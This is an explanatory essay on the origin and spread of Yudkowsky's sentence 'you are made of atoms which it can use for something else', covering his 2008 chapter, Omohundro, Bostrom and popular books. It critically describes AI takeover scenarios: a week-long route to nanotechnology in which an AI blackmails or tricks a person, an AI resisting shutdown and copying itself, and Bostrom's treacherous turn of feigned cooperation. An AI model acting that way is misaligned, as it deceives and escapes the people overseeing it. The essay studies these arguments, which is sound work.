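# "You are made of atoms which it can use for something else": origin, spread and criticism of a sentence about AI

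## The sentence and the 2008 chapter it comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), wrote in 2006 that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but warned in the same sentence that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence has become one of the best-known short statements of the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. It comes from his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, on pages 308 to 345 of a collection that Oxford University Press published in July 2008.

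Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Milan Cirkovic, an astronomer in Belgrade, edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They grouped the dangers by whether they come from nature, unintended consequences or hostile acts. They put Yudkowsky's chapter under unintended consequences, after one on plagues and before one that deals mostly with accidents at particle accelerators. This placement suits his argument, because his worry throughout is that people will build an AI in the confident and mistaken belief that they know what it will do. In his account, neither the makers nor the AI has to intend a disaster.

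### Draft and print

The familiar wording appears in the draft, which Yudkowsky (2006) dated 31 August 2006. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in Palo Alto, California. The printed book has a slightly different line on page 333, with an AI that "neither hates you, nor loves you" and atoms "that it can use for something else".

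The change looks like copy-editing and does not alter the meaning. Elsewhere in the chapter, too, "which" in the draft became "that" in print, and "don't" became "do not". Yudkowsky did update some of the text before publication, since in the printed chapter he gives 2007 as the time of writing when he describes the state of AI research. The passage is in section 9 of the draft and in section 15.10 of the book, under the title "Threats and promises". Two pages later, a cross-reference broken by the renumbering directs readers back to section 15.9 for the argument about nanotechnology, but that section discusses computer hardware.

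Yudkowsky kept the draft on his own website under a licence that lets anyone copy it unaltered if they name him (Yudkowsky 2007). The draft's version spread and the printed one did not, probably because a free file is easier to quote from than an academic hardback. Other variants followed, including "made of atoms" in *But why would the AI kill us*, a post by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute.

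### Terms the argument depends on

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. The usual account of how one might arise goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explain in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that such machines would then find further improvements and quickly become far more intelligent than humans. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

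In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compares an AI's improvement of itself to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. An atom that splits in a reactor releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each splitting causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor the average reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. The average neutron lifetime was about a tenth of a second, so two minutes held 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, but the reactor's behaviour changed abruptly when the average passed 1. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI's improvements to itself could cross a similar threshold. The comparison is a reason to take a sudden leap seriously, but it provides no way to calculate the probability of one.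 Yudkowsky judged sharp jumps likely and declined to offer narrow confidence intervals.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Such an AI might still place some value on human life, whereas an indifferent AI gives human survival no weight, for or against. Soares limits his post to AI that is "truly indifferent" to people and to other sentient life.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, including goals that people would find pointless or monstrous. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that could be brilliant at engineering and strategy but would use that brilliance only to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, but Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter already contains the substance of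 it. Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds on which humanity occupies one tiny circle, and suggests that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a reader has with a petunia. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it leaves open which goals the AIs that people actually build will have.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A paperclip maximizer would need energy, materials and its own continued existence, and so would an AI with the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the academic debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini say that advanced systems are likely to seek power in pursuit of their goals if certain assumptions hold, and that these assumptions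 are open to dispute.

### From a fast mind to control over matter

Yudkowsky opens "Threats and promises" with warnings about the kind of story he is about to tell. Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, although people often judge the detailed version more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. He also warns against a mistake he named the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is to assume that an AI would do something because it could. A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, but it does not follow that the future will be full of them. Despite these warnings, Yudkowsky still tries to "solidify threats and promises".

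Yudkowsky describes three comparisons people use to imagine smarter-than-human AI. Some imagine a gifted individual who patents inventions and makes money on the stock market. Others imagine a civilization from a century or a millennium ahead, and a few imagine something as far above humans as humans are above wolves. He thinks popular writing favours the gifted individual because a hostile genius makes a good opponent, strong enough to create suspense but weak enough to lose in the last chapter. He doubts that AI would advance all the way from amoeba to village idiot and then happen to stop at human genius.

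Yudkowsky's own scenario starts from speed alone. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses around 15,000 attojoules of energy. This is more than a million times the thermodynamic minimum for an irreversible computation at room temperature, which is 0.003 attojoules per bit. He concludes from these figures that it would be physically possible for a brain of the same size and temperature to work a million times as fast. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and a thousand years of thinking in about eight and a half hours.

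An AI that can act only by asking people to do things acts at the speed of people. Yudkowsky argues that this limit would last only until the AI built faster tools, and that nothing in physics requires those tools to be slow. Molecules interact in femtoseconds and picoseconds (quadrillionths and trillionths of a second). He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who in 1992 analysed molecular manipulators capable of more than a million mechanical operations a second. Yudkowsky also imagines human civilization locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre each second. People in that position would use all their ingenuity to find the quickest way to get faster arms.

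He imagines a five-step route by which the AI reaches molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that builds things, including copies of itself, by placing atoms precisely.

1. The AI solves protein folding well enough to design proteins for particular jobs, and works out the DNA that encodes them.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order and ship them by courier. Some of them boasted a turnaround of 72 hours when Yudkowsky was writing.
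3. It finds one person with an internet connection whom it can pay, blackmail or trick into receiving the vials and mixing the contents under the right conditions.
4. The proteins form a very primitive machine in liquid. The machine resembles a ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions, and it too takes instructions from outside, perhaps as patterns of sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
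5. The primitive machine builds a more sophisticated one, which builds another, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology or something better.

Yudkowsky estimates that all this would take about a week from the moment the AI can solve protein folding. A week has 604,800 seconds, so at 31 seconds per subjective year the AI would have roughly 19,500 years to think, which is the figure in the chapter. Without rounding the 31 down, the figure would be about 19,200, which doesn't weaken the argument. A 72-hour wait for a parcel would last more than 8,000 subjective years for the AI.

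The story is most generous to the AI in assuming that it can get nearly everything right by calculation, with almost no trial and error. The AI thinks a million times faster, but laboratories and couriers do not speed up, so each failed batch of proteins would delay it by three days, and it has to finish within a week. Yudkowsky gives no argument that calculation would suffice. He does allow for quicker routes, such as a faster courier, a new combination of existing technologies, or electrical fields that alter biochemical reactions.

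Yudkowsky presents the pathway as something he thought of, not as a forecast. He writes that he is "not that smart" and that with 19,500 years to spend he might come up with a better one. He defends a general pattern, which he compares to breaking into a computer. An intruder combines several small weaknesses to get full control, and tries another way in when the first one fails. Showing that the sound-controlled protein machine would never work therefore removes one example, and Yudkowsky can answer that a cleverer mind would have done something else. But he could give the same answer even if no fast route existed. This makes the argument hard to refute, and for the same reason the answer adds little evidence that the argument is right.

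The first step looks much less exotic now than it did in 2008. Proteins are long chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and predicting the shape from the chain was a major challenge in computational biochemistry for decades. In 2020 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaFold system had reached unprecedented accuracy on the problem. *What is the "protein folding problem"?*, published by The Roots of Progress in response to the announcement, is a short explanation for general readers. Yudkowsky's AI would have to do the reverse and design a protein for a given job, and there has been progress on that too. Wolfram (2025) describes a project in which the group of David Baker, who later shared a Nobel Prize, used a neural network to turn random sequences of amino acids into plausible new proteins. They ran the procedure 2,000 times and made synthetic genes for 129 of the results.

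No molecular nanotechnology followed a week later. That is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because his timeline starts when a general intelligence running a million times faster than a human can solve the problem, and these were specialised tools used by ordinary scientists. However, their success does not support the fourth and fifth steps, on which most of his argument depends. Getting from a few proteins that respond to sound to machinery that can place atoms at will would take an entire field of engineering, which Yudkowsky covers in one bullet point. The gap has bothered readers on LessWrong, the forum he founded. The post *For FAI* (the letters stand for "Friendly AI") criticises stories in which an AI "cracks protein folding" and marvels follow, because they skip over the physics.

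In the scenario, the AI seeks "rapid infrastructure", Yudkowsky's term for any means of changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Nanotechnology is only his leading candidate. Its basic operations are fast, and it can grow exponentially because it has a ready supply of precise parts, namely atoms, with which to copy itself. Atoms first appear in the scenario here, as building material, one page before the famous sentence. If nanotechnology of this sort turned out to be impossible, some other rapid infrastructure might still exist, but it might have no particular use for the matter in a human body. A fleet of automated factories would count, for instance, and present-day factories run on ore and electricity.

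### What the sentence does in its paragraph

The sentence comes immediately after the pathway, in a paragraph about an AI that has already reached the end of it. Yudkowsky calls an AI "Friendly", with a capital F, if its makers have succeeded in giving it the motives they intended, and "unFriendly" if they have not. He writes that an unFriendly AI with molecular nanotechnology or some other rapid infrastructure does not need robot armies, blackmail or subtle economic pressure. It can "repattern all matter in the solar system" according to its optimization target, his term for the region of possible futures toward which a system steers. This kills everyone unless the AI takes into account what happens to "existing patterns such as biology and people". The sentence about hate, love and atoms follows. Yudkowsky then says that the AI is so fast that it has already won by the time a person finishes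 thinking that something ought to be done.

"The AI" in the sentence is the one described in the two sentences before it, which has the technology to rearrange matter at will and does not take people into account when it does so. A reader who meets the line on its own can easily take "the AI" to mean AI in general, but Yudkowsky made no such claim. An AI without the technology still has to reckon with people, whose labour and power stations it may need, and the robots and the blackmail become relevant again. In the next paragraph, Yudkowsky considers what a Friendly AI, which does take people into account, could do with the same technology. He uses disease as his example, saying that cells are not programmable and that an AI that solved that problem would get rid of cancer, diabetes and obesity in the process.

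Blackmail appears twice on page 332 of the book, in connection with two different stages. Before the AI has rapid infrastructure, it depends on at least one human being, and blackmail is one way it might recruit the person who mixes the vials. A few paragraphs later, the AI has that infrastructure, no longer depends on any human, and need not bother with blackmail. The sentence belongs to this second stage.

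Yudkowsky also assumes that the AI will be "unopposed". He defends this a few pages later with what he calls a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some key threshold. In one of his examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before a rival AI and reaches nanotechnology six hours before it, and those six hours may be enough to shut down the rival's research. He admits that other cases are conceivable, including one in which AIs grow slowly and a majority of Friendly ones keep the rest in check. The sentence does not describe that case, because no single AI could repattern anything unopposed.

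The word "patterns" in the condition also matters, because very few of the ways to arrange a human body's atoms would give a living person. Earlier in the chapter, Yudkowsky makes this point about a Toyota Corolla, noting that only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms would give a working car. A process that arranges matter by some standard unrelated to people therefore has practically no chance of producing living people by accident. It follows that the AI in the paragraph would kill people even if it had no reason to target them, unless it had a reason to make an exception.

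### A denial of emotion and a claim about matter

In the first half of the sentence, Yudkowsky denies that the AI has feelings toward people. He explains in the chapter's opening pages why readers would need to be told this. People predict one another by putting themselves in the other's place, which works because human minds are so alike, but they also do it with things that are not human. He recalls the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. He suspects the artists never asked why an insect would find her attractive.

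He also cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects firmly professed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. But after reading stories in which God, for example, saves people from drowning, they retold the stories or answered questions about them as though God were in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in place of God. They treated the computer as humanlike too, though to a lesser degree. Yudkowsky concludes that a person can sincerely believe that an AI is nothing like a human and still picture it as one. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it concerned attention and location, so it isn't direct evidence about whether people expect hatred from a machine.

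An early form of the sentence's first half appears on page 316, where Yudkowsky writes that natural selection is not friendly, "nor does it hate you", and that people still cannot expect to be spared by it. Biologists before the 1960s had often expected natural selection to produce results that a kind person would have chosen, but it did not. The parallel explains why he rejects love as well as hate in the later sentence. A reader who stops expecting a malevolent machine may start hoping for a benevolent one, and Yudkowsky regards both as the same error.

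The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that engineers should give intelligent machines an innate and unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that software which can tell a smile from a frown may respond just as strongly to a tiny picture of a smiley face. While such an AI was weak, it could obtain smiles only by pleasing people, so the design would seem to work. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that the objection does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general, and pointed out that in his design people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness.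 Whether or not the objection applies to Hibbard's design, smiley faces are one example of what the "something else" in the sentence might be.

However, the first half of the sentence covers only emotion. An AI without feelings is not necessarily indifferent to people, since its goals could still require it to protect them, as a Friendly AI's would. The claim that this AI gives human survival no weight is in the preceding sentence, about existing patterns, and is lost when people quote the famous line alone. Yudkowsky's wording is also not quite consistent, since in the same section he writes of "hostile AI", which suggests the attitude he denies.

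The second half of the sentence makes a claim about matter, which is literal in the 2008 chapter. People consist of atoms, the AI has machinery that uses atoms as parts, and it is steering toward an arrangement of atoms other than the one that makes up a person. The first half could be true without the second, since an AI that neither hated nor loved people might have no means of using their atoms, though people might still die from another cause. Yudkowsky's scenario connects the two halves through speed. The AI gains control of all nearby matter within days, before it has had much chance to affect people in slower ways.

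Yudkowsky gives no reason in the second half of the sentence why the AI would use those atoms. He says only that it "can", and to infer from this that it will, without further argument, would be the cheesecake mistake he describes at the start of the section. The rest of the paragraph partly fills this gap, because an AI that is going to rearrange all the matter in the solar system will rearrange human bodies too unless something makes it leave them out. But Yudkowsky is assuming that the AI would want all of the matter. An AI with a modest goal that a single factory could satisfy might have no use for the rest of the planet. To rule that out, he needs some form of instrumental convergence, the claim that more matter and energy would help with nearly any goal, and he does not argue for it in this passage.

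## The same idea in scholarly writing, from Minsky to Bostrom

Before Yudkowsky wrote the sentence, others had imagined machines that take all the matter they can reach. In 2007, after Yudkowsky drafted his chapter but before it was printed, Steve Omohundro gave a general argument for expecting this of almost any advanced AI. Bostrom later combined these examples with Omohundro's argument in his book *Superintelligence*.

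### The Riemann hypothesis and the paperclips

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, usually gets the credit for an early example of the idea. He imagined a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) retell the story in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, where the machine may decide to consume Earth to build supercomputers that can search for a proof more efficiently. They took it from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who report only that Minsky "once suggested" it, so the example has no firm date.

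The goal in the example is harmless and does not involve people. The danger comes entirely from how the machine pursues it, because more computers would help with the search and nobody has limited how much of the planet the machine may use.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length plan for benevolent AI, contains a grander version of the story. An AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis "converts the entire Solar System into computing substrate, exterminating humanity along the way". Yudkowsky attributed the story to an imaginary sceptic attacking a one-paragraph definition of Friendliness, but used it to make a hopeful argument. He wrote that the story is disturbing because everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, already knows that this behaviour is unfriendly. People draw on a great deal of mental complexity to make that judgement, and if an AI could fully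 understand that complexity, its designers might not have to compromise.

A few pages earlier, he had mentioned that some futurists imagine a superintelligent AI as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system, and had considered how a perfectly Friendly AI would do that job. He had therefore already written about a benevolent AI with the power that kills everyone in the 2008 chapter.

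The sceptic's story has much of the content of the later sentence, since the AI takes the matter for its own purpose and people die as a by-product, but it doesn't mention love, hate or atoms. The earliest secure date for the wording is still August 2006, the date of the draft. Yudkowsky had been writing for years on mailing lists such as SL4, a forum about superintelligence, and may have used the line there first.

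Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a paperclip maximizer, an AI that turns first Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky mentioned the example on another mailing list, Extropians, in March of the same year, so it is hard to say which of them thought of it first.

The paperclip example improved on Minsky's in one respect. A machine looking for a proof seems to need computers only until it finds one, and a clever enough idea might let it find the proof without dismantling a planet. A paperclip maximizer needs matter for the paperclips themselves. It never finishes, and each paperclip takes some metal however clever the machine is.

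### Omohundro's argument from any goal

Omohundro, an American computer scientist, thought the problem was much more general than the silly goals a reader might blame in both examples. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would share certain tendencies, including a tendency to acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The paper came out in a conference volume in February 2008, five months before the book with Yudkowsky's chapter.

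In March 2008, Omohundro had ten minutes to present the argument in Memphis. Another speaker, Ron Arkin, had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro replies that a chess robot could be dangerous too, and would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its makers designed it very carefully. Without that care, it would resist attempts to switch it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

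He argues for this conclusion by first defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. Such a system can improve its own software, which is attractive because the benefits of a better algorithm last for the whole of the future. But a careless change might alter the goal, which would be a disaster by the system's present standards. The system therefore has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is and express it as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how desirable it is.

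The system also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit through such inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Competition in markets and in evolution creates pressure to fix only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas an AI that inspected its own code would try to remove all of its weaknesses.

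A system that maximizes in this way will seek more of anything that helps. Omohundro says that having more space, time, free energy and matter helps with almost all goals. Extra resources give an agent more options, and it can leave unused any it doesn't need. Benson-Tilsen and Soares later built this point into a mathematical model. Omohundro adds that the system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting resources.

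The theorem alone doesn't show that an agent would want more matter. An agent whose utility function gave the highest number to sitting still would be consistent, but it would have little use for extra matter. Omohundro also needs the claim that extra matter would serve most goals. This is plausible for chess, pi and paperclips, but in the talk he asserts it for goals in general without argument.

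His list includes matter, but he does not single out the matter in human bodies. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro writes that if others have resources, AIs will be motivated to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". In this account, people own something the AI wants. It might kill them for their power stations, but it might also buy the electricity. In Yudkowsky's sentence, the AI wants what people are made of, which makes a trade much harder to imagine.

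In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues published a version of the argument that doesn't involve using the atoms in people's bodies. In a section titled "Indifference, Not Malice", they cited Omohundro and argued that the danger arises because humans need scarce resources to survive, and AIs may have other uses for them. An AI might, for example, harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. People would be unlikely to survive if it found uses for this energy that served its goals better than supporting human life did.

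### When an AI would have enough

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called Omohundro's two papers on the idea pioneering and named it instrumental convergence. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that filing a tax return is useful to people with all sorts of aims, but one wouldn't normally say that a person has a drive to do it.

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence could use far more than the computers needed to run its mind. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thinking, backup systems and defences, and such projects could easily use more than one planet's worth. People gather far more than they need to live, and a lot of this is about status, mates and influence. But Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to assume that a superintelligence with no society to impress would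 therefore settle for enough computers to run its mind.

He also expects resources to become easier to acquire. Once an AI can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself using material it finds, one successful launch could eventually give it the resources of a large part of the observable universe. Even resources of slight value would then be worth collecting. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use them to calculate better ways of running it and to build stronger defences around it.

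In a footnote, he applies this to an AI that has to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the AI has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring the means to check. The same reasoning would apply to Minsky's machine after it had found its proof.

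Bostrom himself states one condition, that the AI can acquire the extra resources without giving up anything that matters to it. The AI must also care about ever smaller gains in certainty. If its makers had given it a goal that counted as fully achieved at 99 per cent confidence, it would have no reason to continue. Bostrom also allows that expansion may not be worth the resources it takes if the AI lacks efficient technology, or if equally powerful competitors have already taken what is within reach.

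### The argument in *Superintelligence*

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom (2014) argues that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence. By this he means the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world, and could then shape the future without a rival. Because of the orthogonality thesis, nobody can simply assume that it would be benevolent, curious or modest. He adds that a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi is technically a lot easier to build than one that values human welfare, and infers that, without a special effort, the first one may have some such goal. An AI that cared only about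 the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats.

Bostrom then applies this to people, writing that human beings "consist of useful resources (such as conveniently located atoms)" and depend on "many more local resources" to survive and flourish. He concludes that the outcome could easily be that humanity quickly becomes extinct.

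Bostrom's parenthesis about atoms almost certainly echoes Yudkowsky. Bostrom had co-edited the book in which Yudkowsky's sentence appeared, and his 2012 paper quotes the same chapter's passage about monsters on science fiction covers. He calls the atoms "conveniently located", hinting that an AI might use them because they are close to where it would start building, even though they are no better than other atoms.

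Two of Bostrom's premises match assumptions in Yudkowsky's paragraph, that the AI is "unopposed" and that it steers toward an arrangement of matter that has nothing to do with people. Only the premise about open-ended resource acquisition is missing from Yudkowsky's paragraph, and Bostrom takes it almost word for word from his own 2012 paper.

The claim about pi has aged worst. Bostrom needs it to get from the goals an AI could have to the goals it is likely to have. In 2014, it was natural to imagine programmers writing a final goal in code, and a formula for pi is far shorter than a definition of human welfare. Companies now train their leading systems on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust their behavior, and nobody gives them a formula as their only goal. These systems may still acquire goals their makers did not intend, but the ease of writing down a formula for pi is no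 longer a good reason to expect that.

Bostrom's main addition to the 2008 chapter is the point that people depend on their surroundings, which the 2010 paper had anticipated. An AI that never touched a human body could still kill everyone by using the farmland, the water or the sunlight. In chapter 6 of the book, he describes a scenario in which an AI covers Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors and computing centres, and people die from the loss of their habitat.

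Bostrom also gives the AI a reason to kill people deliberately. Humans "might constitute potential threats", he writes, and "certainly constitute physical resources". A footnote in the 2012 paper already had nearly the same wording. He is surer that humans are resources than that they are threats, but those resources could still be worth little to the AI.

Bostrom thinks a clever AI would know that people threaten it most while it is still weak. It would therefore cooperate for as long as they could stop it, then strike "without warning or provocation" once it was strong enough. He calls this the treacherous turn. Such an AI may give human survival no weight at all, but it would have paid very close attention to people. Once it has a decisive advantage, it also has much less to fear from them, so its reason to remove them as a threat weakens just as killing them becomes easy. People could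 still threaten it by building a rival.

In a box in chapter 6, Bostrom retells Yudkowsky's story about reaching nanotechnology in a week as one way an AI might take over. The argument of chapter 8 doesn't depend on that story. It assumes only that the first superintelligence gets its advantage somehow, so a reader who finds the mail-order proteins absurd can still accept the conclusion. Without nanotechnology, however, Bostrom's remark about convenient atoms is less well supported, because other machinery might have no use for a human body. His point about local resources is unaffected, since ordinary factories and power plants could use those up.

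Later in chapter 8, Bostrom returns to the Riemann hypothesis as an example of "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, explains this term as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure at people's expense. In Bostrom's version, the AI turns the solar system into material for computing, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who had wanted the answer. He had used a similar ending in a 2002 paper on existential risks, where the machine kills the person who asked the question. In Minsky's example, as others retell it, the fate of people is only implied. Bostrom makes it explicit that the AI's goal is to settle the question, not to tell anyone the answer.

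The same post quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that visions of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker adds that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom could agree, since this is close to his own orthogonality thesis. But the remark about alpha males does not apply to his argument, because the AI he describes takes resources only to pursue a goal such as calculating pi, not to dominate anyone.

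A commenter under the post made a better objection, using the example of an AI told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. If the AI cannot understand the second part of the instruction, the commenter argued, there is no reason to think it can understand the first. Bostrom begins to answer this in his chapter, where he writes that an AI may understand what people meant but have a final goal other than doing it. The disagreement is then about whether its makers could get the whole instruction into its goals. Bostrom doesn't say they couldn't, and he counts the question among the "loose ends" of his argument.

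## How books, newspapers and forums passed the sentence on

Yudkowsky's sentence had already appeared in a book for general readers by the time Bostrom wrote about conveniently located atoms in 2014. Since then, far more people have probably come across it in popular books, magazines and forum posts than in the 2008 chapter. The writers who repeated it seldom included the paragraph around it, and several changed the words.

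### Barrat and the field mice

James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, interviewed the novelist Arthur C. Clarke in 2000 for a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Clarke told him that people would probably have to compete with superintelligent machines for survival, and felt that people would lose. This contradicted everything Barrat had believed about AI, so he began interviewing researchers.

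Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) warns that AI could drive humanity to extinction. Like Yudkowsky, Barrat argues that it is a fallacy to conclude that a superintelligence will dislike people, and just as irrational to conclude that it will love them and want to protect them. People name hurricanes and shake their fists at them, he says, but a hurricane is no more trying to kill anyone than it is trying to make sandwiches.

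Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, a collection of passages chosen by readers, includes Yudkowsky's sentence in the wording of the 2006 draft, with "made out of atoms" and "which". Barrat also gives his own version in the book's first chapter, writing that a superintelligence "does not have to hate us before choosing to use our molecules" for some purpose other than keeping people alive.

Barrat illustrates this with animals. People do not consult field mice before ploughing up their dens, or ask laboratory monkeys for their opinion before crushing their heads to study sports injuries, yet they hate neither animal. The comparison helps explain how a much cleverer creature could kill without malice. But a farmer wants the land and has no use for the molecules in a mouse. The researchers do want the monkeys' bodies, but as living experimental subjects, not raw material. Barrat's examples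 therefore support the first half of Yudkowsky's sentence much better than the second. A writing textbook later reprinted the passage with an exercise in which students explain his analogies and evaluate how effective they are.

Barrat quoted the sentence again in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, a Smithsonian magazine interview about the new book. In this version the AI "does not love you, nor does it hate you", and the sentence ends with "atoms it can use for something else". Putting love before hate became much better known after Yudkowsky himself used that order in 2023, about nine years after the interview. In the next sentence, Barrat said that if nobody can build ethics into machines, people will be creating "super-intelligent psychopaths". This compared AI to a type of human just after denying that it has human feelings. The magazine put a picture from one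 of the *Terminator* films at the top of the page.

The libertarian magazine Reason reviewed the book under the headline *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, a reference to the same films. The reviewer first gives a different motive for killing people, that a superintelligence may decide they could harm it. He or she then adds that even an AI that felt safe might decide that humans are "a resource that could be put to better use", and quotes Yudkowsky. This is a fair explanation of the sentence, and the order of the motives is sensible, since the atoms matter most when the AI has nothing to fear.

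### Chivers and the title

The British science writer Tom Chivers used the first clause as the title of his book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, published in hardback on 13 June 2019. Chivers (2019) describes the Rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the LessWrong forum, and tries to decide how seriously to take their fear of AI. The publisher's description opens with the whole sentence, but with "made of atoms" instead of the draft's "made out of atoms".

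The most likely reason for the title is that the clause gives the wrong impression on its own. *Mind of its own* (2019), a leading article in the British Anglican newspaper Church Times, remarked that the title "sounds reassuring" and then misquoted the rest slightly, with people "made up of atoms". The joke depends on the 2006 word order, because *The AI Does Not Love You* would have sounded like a warning from the start.

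The clause also suits Chivers's argument. According to his literary agency's description of the book, he thinks that films and novels give AI emotions and moral values because the human mind is the only general intelligence anyone has come across. He calls this a serious mistake, since human minds came from a long series of evolutionary accidents and an artificial one need not resemble them. The title contradicts such films by denying that the AI feels hatred. The cover fits the argument less well, because it gives the machine a hand and so comes close to the humanlike picture of AI that Chivers was asking readers to give up. The journalist Singal, in *Win A Copy Of A Fascinating Book About Human Rationality, Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a robot hand and a human hand reaching toward each other in the manner of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*.

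Chivers uses paperclips and Mickey Mouse to explain how an AI could do harm without ill will. In Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey plays a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water, finds that he cannot stop it, and chops it up with an axe, only for every splinter to become another broom. The brooms do what he told them, and he nearly drowns when the room floods. Church Times took this to show what can go wrong when programmers overlook even one eventuality, which is a good account of the paperclip maximizer too. The danger to Mickey comes from the water, though, and has nothing to do with the matter in his body.

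Chivers did not claim that the sentence was a correct prediction. The economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, printed part of his conclusion before the book was published, in a post titled *The AI Does Not Hate You*. Chivers doesn't think that AI will definitely destroy humanity, but he doesn't think it so unlikely that people can ignore it. He sees a small but real chance that future generations will credit Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their mailing lists with saving the world. In the most personal part of the book, Paul Crowley, a Google engineer, tells Chivers that he doesn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age. This could mean that they will be killed or that medicine will abolish ageing. Chivers thought about the first possibility until he was in tears.

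### How reviewers read Chivers

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed the book on his blog in October 2019 and called it a triumph. In *Book Review*, he explains the book's title by saying that if people do not take extreme care to align a superhuman AI's values with their own, it might obliterate them "almost instantly as a byproduct" of pursuing whatever it does value. This is closer to the 2008 paragraph than most short versions, because it keeps the speed and the condition that the AI does not share human values. It leaves out the technology that was supposed to make the speed possible.

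Aaronson compares this to the woolly mammoths and moas that people wiped out, and the gorillas and rhinos they are wiping out now. Some of these examples fit the sentence about atoms better than Barrat's mice do, because the people who hunted moas in New Zealand wanted the meat. But the hunters killed each bird on purpose, so "byproduct" describes only the extinction of the species. Hunters also kill gorillas, which are losing their forests as well, and poachers kill rhinos for their horns. Aaronson's list covers several ways for a stronger species to destroy a weaker one, and readers could take any of them as the comparison he meant.

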